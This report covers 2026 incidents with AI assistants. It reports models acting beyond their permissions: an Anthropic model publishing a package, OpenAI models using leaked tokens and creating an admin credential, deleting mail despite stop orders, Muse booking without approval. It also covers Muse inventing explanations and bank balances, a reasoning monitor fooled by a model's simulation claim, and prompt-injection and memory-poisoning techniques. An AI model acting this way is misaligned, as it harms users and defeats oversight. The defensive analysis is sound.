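Anthropic itself moved towards the second view. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because the models had written that they believed everything around them was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on these statements. The model that published the Python package had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model mostly attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the task, it took a severely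 harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic still thinks, plausibly, that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents.

The fault view fits the deletions at home well, because Davidov's photographs were recovered and little harm remained. It fits the break-ins badly, because no backup can restore the privacy of a stranger's database or the secrecy of a password that has been read. An ordinary bug also tends to cause the same failure each time, which lets a developer find and fix it, whereas a model blocked from one route may look for another.

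Assistants are like insiders in the access they have, so the advice to limit that access and watch how it gets used applies to them too, though a person with one laptop should start with the backup. The comparison can mislead when it comes to deterrence and motive. Companies deter dishonest employees with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, and investigators look for a motive such as money or a grudge. These methods don't work on a model, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond finishing the task.

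### Making damage reversible

A snapshot is a record of a disk's contents at one moment. It takes up little space at first, because the system only has to keep the old version of data that later changes or is deleted. On a Mac, the backup program Time Machine makes a snapshot every hour and keeps it for about a day. These snapshots would be enough to undo most accidents of this kind, provided that the user notices in time and the assistant can't delete them. Criminals who encrypt files for ransom routinely delete Windows' snapshots first. This requires administrator rights, so an assistant should not have them.

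A snapshot on the same disk is lost if the disk fails, and the assistant may have access to a backup drive that stays plugged in. At least one copy should therefore be somewhere the assistant's account can't write to. Online storage that synchronises folders doesn't count as such a copy, because it copies deletions too. Davidov could recover files from it only because Apple delays the final erasure.

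Delayed erasure would help in more places. When Anna deletes a file with the mouse, it goes to the Trash, but a typed command usually removes it at once, and assistants mostly type commands. A developer can give the assistant a deletion tool that uses the Trash, but an assistant that may run any command can still delete files another way or overwrite them, which the Trash doesn't cover. It is safer to let the assistant work on a copy of the folder and have Anna accept the changes at the end, ideally after checking a list of what was removed.

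Limits on bulk actions reduce how much is lost before anyone reacts. If an assistant deletes two messages a second and Anna needs two minutes to reach the computer, she loses 240 messages. If the mail program requires a new approval after every 20 deletions, she loses 20, however far away she is. The mail program or mail service has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the model could be lost in a summary, as Yue's order was. Big clean-ups then require extra prompts, which Anna may approve without reading. Such limits also don't protect secrets, since a thief needs only one password file.

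Short-lived credentials are better suited to that problem. If a token expires after an hour, neither an attacker nor a straying model can use a copy that later turns up in an old file. The exposed tokens that OpenAI's models used at Hugging Face would not have worked if they had expired before the models tried them. Expiry doesn't help if someone gets the key that creates the tokens. In one of OpenAI's test runs, a model found such a key left over from earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

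### Stopping an assistant from outside

Yue's messages from her phone failed because they only asked the assistant to stop. A stop control should not depend on the model obeying a message, or even reading it. It has to end the assistant's program and everything that program has started, including jobs scheduled for later. It must also work remotely, since people give assistants chores so that they can leave the room.

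Many online services already have a page where the user can withdraw an app's access from a phone. If Yue's assistant had connected to her mail as one of these apps, withdrawing its access would have stopped the deletions while the Mac mini was still running. Withdrawing access is worth trying once before an emergency.

An assistant running unattended needs an automatic stop. The crudest is a fixed limit on time or computing, which was all that ended Anthropic's January run. Since the incidents, Anthropic has added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. It paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it installed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In later trials these monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the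 Python package case because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was a simulation. Monitors should therefore judge an assistant mainly by its actions.

Somebody also has to be willing to use the control. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on June 27, two weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, but they didn't think an alert about odd network traffic was a good enough reason. Stopping an assistant on a laptop too early usually means repeating only a few minutes of work, so Anna can do it on a much weaker suspicion.

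## Meta's Muse, a Mac user's messages and Apple's response

Meta launched Muse, an assistant for people with no technical knowledge, on September 8, 2026. Like OpenClaw on a Mac mini, Muse runs on a separate computer, but this one is a virtual machine that belongs to Meta. Later that month, a columnist alleged that Muse had read messages on his Mac that he had declined to share. Days later, Apple announced stricter controls on such access, and critics worried that Apple's own assistant, Siri, would not have to follow them.

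### A computer in Meta's cloud

According to Meta's launch announcement, each user gets a dedicated virtual machine that holds both the assistant and the user's data. Anna would write to Muse in its app or on WhatsApp, as she would to a friend. Muse can browse the web, fill in forms and buy things, and it keeps working after she closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions.

A supervising program called the Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine but separately from Muse. It has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and asks Anna when necessary. Muse can use her passwords without seeing them, because they are stored separately. Muse is also supposed to check with her before it sends an email or buys something, and to show her a complete record of what it has done.

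In the rental papers example, the Sentinel could block the upload of the password file even if the white sentence had fooled Muse. This is a better safeguard than telling the model to be careful, because it doesn't depend on the model that read the sentence. But Meta calls the Sentinel an agent, which suggests that it also relies on a language model, and planted text might mislead that model too. In its announcement, Meta doesn't mention a similar check on what Muse collects from the user's own devices.

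Moving the assistant to the cloud protects Anna's disk from some of the assistant's mistakes, but Meta then holds her data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta can use what people ask its models unless they turn this off. Meta promised to keep conversations away from its advertising systems. It also promised a "Confidential VM" for later in the year, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta couldn't read the contents. This implies that Meta can technically read what is stored in the ordinary version.

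Users also depend on the software that separates their virtual machines from each other and from Meta. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that engineers had found several flaws in this software in the weeks before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their virtual machine and reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The problem was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it. They also restricted which network addresses Muse's machines could reach, which should limit the damage if somebody finds another way out.

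According to an internal post, this work began on August 27 and took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch. A source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay. Meta now offers $300,000 to anyone who finds a new flaw of this kind. The sum is reasonable, because a broken sandbox here could expose many people's files rather than those on one person's laptop.

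### What four macOS permissions expose

Muse also has a Mac app that lets it work on the user's own computer. This partly undoes the separation, much as pairing a laptop with OpenClaw's gateway does. The virtual machine limits what Muse can reach inside Meta, but only macOS and Meta's app limit what it can reach on the Mac.

The app doesn't run in a sandbox. macOS still asks for consent before an app opens files in certain places, which Apple lists as Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. Four other permissions give an app broader access.

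| Permission | What it lets an app do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Read protected files without asking for each kind | Mail, the whole Messages history, browsing history, almost any document |
| Accessibility | Read and operate the windows of other programs | Text in open windows, and anything the user could reach by clicking and typing |
| Screen Recording | Take pictures of the screen | Whatever is visible, including chats that the app couldn't read as files |
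| Automation | Send commands to another program | Whatever that program can reach, including protected files if it has Full Disk Access |

Full Disk Access exposes the most data at once. Messages keeps its history in a single database in the user's Library folder, so an app with this permission can copy years of conversations without opening Messages. Apple intended the permission for backup software, which needs to read everything, but people also give it to disk utilities and to Terminal, the program for typing commands. North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* warns that programs run inside Terminal can then read the database too, and recommends Santa, a Mac security tool that can restrict the folder to Apple's own Messages software.

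Apple designed Accessibility for people with disabilities, who may need software to read a window aloud or press its buttons. An assistant needs the same abilities to fill in a form for Anna. With Accessibility and Screen Recording, it mostly sees what is currently on the screen, but because it can click and scroll, it can also open old conversations.

None of these permissions is limited to a particular task. If Anna lets Muse see her screen to help with a spreadsheet, the same permission covers a chat with her doctor in the next window. Copilot Actions avoids some of this by running in a separate Windows account with its own desktop.

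### Two settings and a refusal

Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote in late September that Muse had read his private messages on his Mac and uploaded them. He said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages, but later found the connection turned on in Muse's settings. The story spread fast, and AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) accused Muse of "stealing" messages.

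Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, disputed the claim. He said Muse can read Messages only if both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages Connector in Muse are turned on.

In a follow-up article, Aten seemed to suggest that Muse could still read his messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found the order of events confusing and noted that this version, if true, might point to a security flaw in macOS. A simpler explanation is that Muse may have copied messages to its virtual machine while the permission was on, and turning the permission off wouldn't have deleted the copy.

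Two independent developers then examined what macOS allows. Manton Reece makes Micro.blog, a blogging app whose Mac version, like Muse's, has no sandbox. In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), he describes adding a few lines of code to Micro.blog that tried to open the Messages database on his own Mac. macOS blocked the attempt because Micro.blog didn't have Full Disk Access.

His other idea was that Muse might have used a program that already had the permission. He wrote code to make Terminal read the database, but macOS interrupted with a window requesting permission for Micro.blog to control Terminal. Reece said Aten would have noticed that window.

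Jeff Johnson, a developer who writes about Mac security, tried to reproduce Aten's experience. Heer quotes his conclusion that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point: "There's no other plausible explanation."

### What the tests settle

The tests make it very unlikely that Muse got the database without Full Disk Access. Reece goes a little too far when he writes that no amount of mischief by Meta could override the block, since researchers occasionally find ways around macOS protections. But a secret flaw is a less likely explanation than Full Disk Access being switched on, possibly by Aten himself.

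Johnson's conclusion also applies only to the database. In November, Reuters showed that Muse could read Signal chats on a Mac through Accessibility and screenshots. It could presumably have read an open Messages window the same way, without Full Disk Access. That explanation fits Aten's account less well if Muse uploaded his message history, but Reece's tests don't rule it out.

They also don't cover the Messages Connector. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, but the connector is a setting in Meta's software, and macOS can't check whether it reflects the user's choice. Suppose Aten turned on Full Disk Access for some other task and refused the connector, but a bug turned the connector on anyway. macOS would have allowed Muse to read the messages, because Full Disk Access already covered them. Meta's claim that both settings were on and Aten's claim that he had refused would then both be true.

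Nobody outside Meta can now establish whether this happened. Aten's Mac may show part of it, because macOS keeps a list of the permissions each app has. tcc-viewer's *macOS Privacy Permissions* describes a tool that shows when the user granted them. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27, the 2026 version, moved the user's list to a place where attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer alter it. That makes the list better evidence than either side's memory, but it wouldn't show what Muse displayed when Aten declined or how the connector came to be on. To find that out, somebody would need the exact version of the app he used and Meta's records from his virtual machine.

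### Why the assistant's explanation is not a log

Muse's initial explanation to Aten was that it had read his notifications. Reece thinks it clearly made this up.

When the program around the model calls a tool, a few lines of ordinary code log the time, the tool and the file. If someone later asks the model for an explanation, it produces one the way it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to follow the question. The explanation may well be correct if the record of the tool call is still in the model's input. But if the call took place in an earlier session, or a summary has left it out, the model has no record to check and will often answer anyway.

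That answer will tend to sound plausible, because the training rewards plausible text. Notifications were a sensible guess, since assistants do learn about messages through them, and Muse itself turned out to do so on Android.

The false explanation is therefore weak evidence that Meta was hiding anything. If Muse had instead told Aten that it had ignored his refusal, many people would have taken this as proof against Meta, but it would also have been weak evidence, because the model might have invented it just as easily. The apology that OpenClaw gave Summer Yue after deleting her mail is of equally little use to an investigator.

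The audit trail that Meta promised could be much more useful if ordinary code writes it and the model can't edit it. A user should look there before asking the assistant what it did. But the trail is stored on Meta's computers, which is a drawback in a dispute with Meta.

### The Signal message was real

Meta's own staff complained about Muse in November. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than two dozen internal posts, many from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse. By then, people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times. The posts describe two different problems that are easy to confuse because in both cases the user receives an unexpected message about something private.

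One employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague had found that on Android phones, Muse was set by default to read push notifications, which often include the text of new messages.

To see whether this could happen again, Reuters got help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications, and on a Mac, it combined Accessibility and screenshots. Both times it bypassed the Connector, the Meta tool where users choose which apps Muse may use. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

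Like Recall on Windows, Muse read the messages after the device had decrypted them for display. Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026) points out that this did not break Signal's encryption. On Android, Anna could protect herself by withdrawing Muse's access to notifications or by setting Signal to leave the message text out of them.

Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. According to *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), the company said that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must allow Accessibility and Screen Recording and then confirm this again in the settings. It also said that employees and the public use different versions of Muse.

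The last point might explain why Meta's staff found the Android permission on by default while the company says that users have to opt in, but it doesn't explain the tests, which reproduced the access outside Meta. The extra confirmations on the Mac don't resolve the main complaint either. They cover the screen and control of the computer, and a person can agree to both without realising that this overrides the list of apps in the Connector. Waldvogel (2026) quotes Reuters' reading of the results, that Meta interprets its users' permissions "broadly", which seems fair. Meta could remedy this by making Muse ignore Signal's notifications and skip its windows if Anna hasn't connected Signal, even when the operating system allows access to them.

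### The bank balances were probably invented

Another employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures were somebody else's. Other staff got messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. One employee received an offer to contact the seller of a coffee table, which looked like part of a stranger's conversation.

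If these details were real, Muse had mixed up its users' data, and the separate virtual machines had failed at their main purpose. But a member of Meta's Superintelligence team offered another explanation in early November. Muse has built-in prompts that push it to start conversations between sessions, and when it had nothing real to report, it apparently made something up. He said the inventions tended to involve uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and that some people had received updates on imaginary Bitcoin holdings.

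The explanation is believable because a model that has to produce a helpful update will usually produce one, and a bank balance is a typical update. It also fits the employee's report that he had never given Muse any banking information. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't say who confirmed them, while Paul reports that Reuters couldn't establish whether the details belonged to real people. Meta could check by searching its users' data for the two balances, but neither an outsider nor the employee who received them can tell a stranger's balance from an invented one.

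Meta's staff could more easily verify the Signal reminder, because the employee could open Signal and see whether her sister had written. An unexpected message that matches something on the user's device suggests that the assistant has access to it, though a vague one ("you have an unanswered message") could be a lucky guess.

Invented messages still do harm. If Muse falsely reports a low balance, Anna may move money she needed elsewhere, and after several false alarms she may ignore a true one. Invented messages also make real leaks harder to find, because Meta can dismiss a real leak as a hallucination.

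*‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a complaint that fits neither group, from an employee who said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If so, the check before purchases that Meta had promised at launch didn't work. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does.

### Apple's notice and the test versions that followed

Apple published a notice to developers on October 2, a few days after Aten's article. The notice didn't name Meta, but MacDailyNews' *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access* (2026) linked it to the complaints about Muse, as did most other commentators. Apple wrote that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed everything on a Mac "without users’ full knowledge and understanding", and that this could also harm the people a user communicates with. It promised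 to require "very explicit user action" to grant such access.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, noted that Apple had given no date or details. Developers of ordinary software were uneasy, partly because the notice described Full Disk Access as something for backup apps. Heer had given that access to disk utilities and even a design program so that they wouldn't keep interrupting him.

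The first changes appeared on November 16 in the second test version of macOS 27.3, and they include new windows that explain the risks of Full Disk Access. Federico Viticci, a longtime reviewer of Apple software, responded with an article titled *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported the next day, in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, that Apple had also divided some of the broad permissions. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple told Reuters that an update had restricted the Accessibility route and added permissions specifically for agents.

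A later test version added Private Folders, which Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describes as a way for an app to request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. macOS 27.3 was still in testing on December 4, so most Mac users did not yet have any of these controls.

Private Folders is the most valuable of the changes because it doesn't depend on the user reading a warning. Under Full Disk Access, Anna can't let an assistant search her mail without also giving it access to her messages, and only the assistant's own settings can keep it from reading them. With a separate permission for each folder, macOS can block that access itself. Even if a bug turned on Aten's connector, macOS would have kept Muse out of the Messages folder as long as he had given it access only to other folders.

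The new windows will probably help less, because people tend to click through warnings, particularly if the assistant's setup instructions say to expect them. The windows do make it harder for a user to grant every permission by accident.

Neither change makes it safe to share the Messages folder. If Anna grants access so that Muse can find one address, Muse can read her whole message history, including all her brother's messages. A narrower permission could cover a single conversation or the past week, but Messages would have to support it.

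### Siri doesn't have to ask

Apple sets the rules for assistants on the Mac and also makes one of them. On macOS 27, Siri and Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can use an app unless the user excludes it, while an assistant from another company has to request each permission. Heer expects Apple to exempt Siri from the new requests too, and worries that large platform owners will use privacy and security arguments to hold back competitors.

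Heer has a good historical argument. Siri has been able to read and send messages since 2011 and has had practically no competition on Apple's devices. He thinks the lack of competition is part of the reason Siri was so poor for a decade. Even an assistant from a company he trusted would struggle against a rival built into the system, and would struggle more if Apple cut back Full Disk Access. He doesn't think Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but the effect on competitors would be the same either way.

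Apple is also somewhat selective in its concern for the people at the other end of a conversation. Heer points out that, by default, iCloud backups contain a user's Messages history in a form Apple can decrypt. Anna can turn on stronger encryption for her own backups but not for her brother's.

One decent reason to treat Siri differently is that Anna already trusts Apple with the operating system, which can read anything on the Mac, so a permission window for Siri wouldn't protect her from a dishonest Apple. Muse adds another company, with its own servers and commercial interests. Refusing Muse access keeps her messages from a company that might have no other way to get them.

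But even if Apple is honest, Siri can make mistakes or follow instructions planted in text it reads. Permissions limit the harm from both, whoever made the assistant, so the reason for exempting Siri doesn't cover these risks.

Signal doesn't accept the distinction either. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (Starks, 2026) reported that on November 20 Signal began blocking screenshots in its iPhone app to keep chats away from Siri AI, the new version of Siri, and added a similar defence on Android against assistants such as Google's Gemini. Signal objects that once an assistant has captured a chat, the text goes into a database or onto a server that Signal doesn't control. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) quotes Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, who calls the fix "incomplete" because assistants can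 still reach content stored as files on the device.

Signal's Mac app has no such protection. Mac users have to exclude Signal in Siri's settings themselves, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). Even then, the other person's device may still capture the conversation. So although Apple is now making Muse ask more clearly on Macs, Anna has to know that Siri may read her Signal chats before she can refuse.

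The iPhone blocked Muse in the Reuters tests because Apple gives third-party iPhone apps very little access to each other. This restriction also makes it hard for any third-party assistant to do what Siri does. If Apple makes macOS's restrictions more like the iPhone's, Mac users will be safer from assistants like Muse but will have fewer alternatives to Apple's.

Other companies that block AI assistants have similarly mixed interests. JPMorgan Chase won't let them act on customers' accounts, and Amazon won't let Muse shop in its store, according to Ma. A bank has an obvious security reason, but a shop may also prefer that customers browse its pages themselves.

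The competition objection is strongest against Siri's exemption and rather weak against the new controls. Leaving Full Disk Access as it was would give rivals a fairer chance, but only by letting them read far more than most tasks require. Apple could instead make Siri request the same folders, in the same windows, with access off until the user agrees. Siri would then be less convenient, since it would no longer work with everything from the first day. Apple would also have a reason to keep the requests short and clear, because its own customers would complain if they weren't.

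## Advertising and the assistant's knowledge of its user

Permissions control what an assistant can read, but not what happens to the information afterwards. The company that runs the assistant can use what it learns about Anna to sell her things, and outside companies can influence what the assistant recommends. A setting that prevents one of these usually doesn't prevent the other.

### Muse's pages on its users

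Booth (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, analysed the internal instructions of Meta's assistant, Muse, for TIME. The article describes profiles, which Muse updates every hour, of the user and the people who come up in the user's chats, messages and emails. The profiles record how these people met the user, which interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. If Anna used Muse, it could keep a page on her brother that mentions their last quarrel. According to Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, people who have never installed Muse, like Anna's brother, can't opt out.

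The instructions also tell Muse to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud" and to note which nudges work, giving the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Every night, Muse analyses the day's conversations.

Much of this would be useful to an honest assistant. An assistant arranging a dinner for Anna should know which of her friends aren't speaking to each other. The notes on nudges are harder to defend, because whatever gets Anna to book a dentist's appointment might also get her to buy something she doesn't need. Booth doesn't report any instruction to use the notes for selling.

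Meta didn't dispute the findings. It told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to users to help them, and that the data doesn't reach Meta's advertising system or other people's assistants. Yet the instructions describe how Muse assistants on many virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons". Each assistant must first remove names and other identifying details. Meta said it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly from one machine to another.

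Removing Anna's name, if the assistant does it thoroughly, protects her from a stranger who might read about her. But the lesson remains just as valuable to a company that wants to influence people, because a rule about when nudges persuade users can be applied without her name.

The evidence for the profiles is good. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a separate Wired report that security researchers extracted instructions for Muse to keep pages on users' contacts. Users can also open the files in Muse's file browser. But the instructions show only what Meta wanted Muse to do, and a model may not follow them consistently.

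EPIC, a US privacy organisation, had criticised Muse four days before TIME's article. In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder rightly warned that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest, which Muse doesn't have. She also raised the suspicion that Meta built Muse mainly to collect personal data. That suspicion is reasonable given Meta's business, but nobody has shown that Muse's profiles reach the advertising system.

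### What Meta's advertising policy covers

Under a policy that took effect on December 16, 2025, Meta uses what people type or say to its other AI products to personalise ads and other content, according to EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight* (2025). Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, gave the example of someone who asks Meta AI about a family holiday and then sees travel videos and hotel ads. Fortune (2025) reported that the policy also covers questions spoken to Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

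Harris said many people already assumed Meta did this. Even if that is true, assuming it isn't the same as agreeing to it. EPIC and 35 other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate and suspend the practice. EPIC also wanted the agency to finish its long-pending changes to a 2020 order against Meta. Those changes would, among other things, ban Meta from making money from children's data.

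If Anna asks Meta AI about hotels, her question may therefore affect the ads she sees, but the same question to Muse shouldn't. This difference depends on a promise that Meta can change. Meta gave users about eleven weeks' notice before it began using chatbot conversations for ads. The promise also covers only the advertising system, not the suggestions and purchases Muse makes. Meta could favour a partner's shop in those suggestions without sending any data to the advertising system, though there is no evidence that it does.

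### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. People on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them. By the end of August, ad income had reached a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October 21, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

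Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. According to OpenAI, the system considers the current conversation, the ad's text and the page the ad links to. Advertisers can add hints about suitable topics. If the user has turned on personalisation, the system may also use past chats and memory.

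OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it labels ads and visibly separates them from the answers. It says advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. The company also tries to keep ads out of sensitive conversations, such as those with emotionally vulnerable users.

Users can inspect and delete their ad history and the interests the system has inferred, as Search Engine Land reported. They can turn personalisation off, but the current chat still determines which ads they see. To avoid ads altogether, they have to pay for a higher plan or accept fewer free messages. OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explained that ads are based only on the topic on the screen until a user receives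 the personalisation prompt.

Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes tools that let shops send OpenAI "conversion data", records of what people did after seeing an ad. OpenAI may therefore learn that Anna bought hiking boots, although the shop can't read her chat about them.

The boundary between ad and answer is less clear in a newer format. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September. A user who clicks an ad in this format can talk to a business-sponsored assistant. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's own answers presumably doesn't extend to that conversation.

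| Assistant | Documented use of what it learns | Possible use that nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Meta chooses ads and other content partly from conversations | Answers that favour advertisers |
| Muse | Hourly profiles; lessons without names that improve the product | Profiles that feed the advertising system; nudges timed to sell something |
| ChatGPT | The current chat selects ads, as do past chats and memory if the user allows it | Ads that change the answers |

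### A summary button that writes to memory

Companies can also influence an assistant without its maker's consent. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a technique it calls "AI recommendation poisoning", which uses buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

A website can have a button that links to an AI assistant. Most major assistants let such a link include a ready-made request, after "?q=" in the address. Suppose Anna clicks one of these buttons on a travel blog. Her assistant opens with a request to summarize the article and to remember the blog as a trusted source for travel advice. Anna gets her summary, and the assistant may save the instruction in its persistent memory. If it does, the program adds that memory to the model's input when she asks about hotels a month later, and the model may treat it as her own preference.

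Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Besides asking the assistant to trust them, some companies put whole advertising texts into its memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, such as the CiteMET package, which let website owners add these buttons easily. Promoters of the tools called them a "growth hack".

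These are counts of attempts. Microsoft didn't measure how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether anyone bought something as a result. It noted that success varied between assistants and over time. But it looked mainly at email, so it would have missed buttons that people found while browsing.

Microsoft has since added protections to Copilot that filter known patterns, separate the user's instructions from outside content and let users see stored memories. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Separating instructions from content is harder here than in ordinary prompt injection, because the planted text arrives in the box where Anna types her own requests. An assistant could require the user's confirmation before saving a memory from a request that a link had filled in.

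### Paid entries in the tools an assistant uses

An assistant also encounters ads when it looks something up. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to outside tools such as a shop's product search. The server that runs a tool can include paid items in the results, and the model then decides what to tell the user about them.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) examined 101,363 public servers in November and found signs of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%), but couldn't examine servers that require a login. Of the 6,499 ads collected from 226 servers, only 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination.

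The servers also adapted the ads to the request. Pouryousef and colleagues compared the ads in two responses by dividing the number that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An overlap of 1 means the ads were identical. Repeating the same query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing only the intent, for example from only naming a topic to expressing a wish to buy, lowered the overlap by 0.40. For 45% of the tools, changing the topic had no effect on the ads.

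Web pages can also carry ads aimed at assistants. A version of Booth's article marked up for AI programs opens with a long ad for the Project Management Institute, which sells professional certificates. The ad includes a prepared answer to the question of whether the institute's certificate is worth getting. It is clearly labeled "sponsored content", but an assistant that later answers the same question for Anna may leave the label out.

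### What an assistant buys

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested how such signals affect an assistant that shops by itself. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time, in categories such as toothpaste and washing machines. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and labels to generate 500 arrangements per category, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose.

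From the choices, they estimated a score U for each product, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and labels. The probability that the model picks product j is:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. A label that adds β to the score multiplies the product's odds by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, a "Sponsored" label had a β of −0.135, which lowers a 10% chance to 8.9%. The other two models lowered it to about 8%. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised the same 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

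The models were somewhat less likely to choose products openly advertised as sponsored, but much more likely to choose products the shop recommended. A seller who knows this would rather pay for a good position or an endorsement than for a placement labelled "sponsored". Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to select a product when it was moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much.

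Sellers could also gain by rewriting their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite the description of one product at a time, without inventing features. The product's share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was shopping. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a few added more than 20 points.

All three models are now old, and an update to Gemini during the study moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the exact figures won't hold for current assistants. Because of such changes, a seller has to keep adjusting to new models, much as websites adjust to changes in search engines.

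### What people choose when an assistant recommends

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found in two experiments that people who make the final choice themselves are also easy to influence. In the experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, either with a search engine or by chatting with one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. They also measured how well participants could identify the promoted books, and gave a zero to anyone who noticed no bias.

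| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

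Placement alone had little effect on how often conversations ended with a sponsored book, while persuasion by the model nearly tripled the rate. Labels barely reduced it, and the drop could be due to chance. The models rarely lied. Conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored book when the model had added warnings to its descriptions of the other books or described them without enthusiasm, and it is hard to object to any single sentence in such descriptions.

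The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on expensive purchases, since a person who picks the wrong novel loses little. Real advertisers, however, would match products to the person instead of choosing them at random. More importantly, Salvi and colleagues told the models to persuade, so their results show what a company could do with its assistant but aren't evidence that Meta or OpenAI does it.

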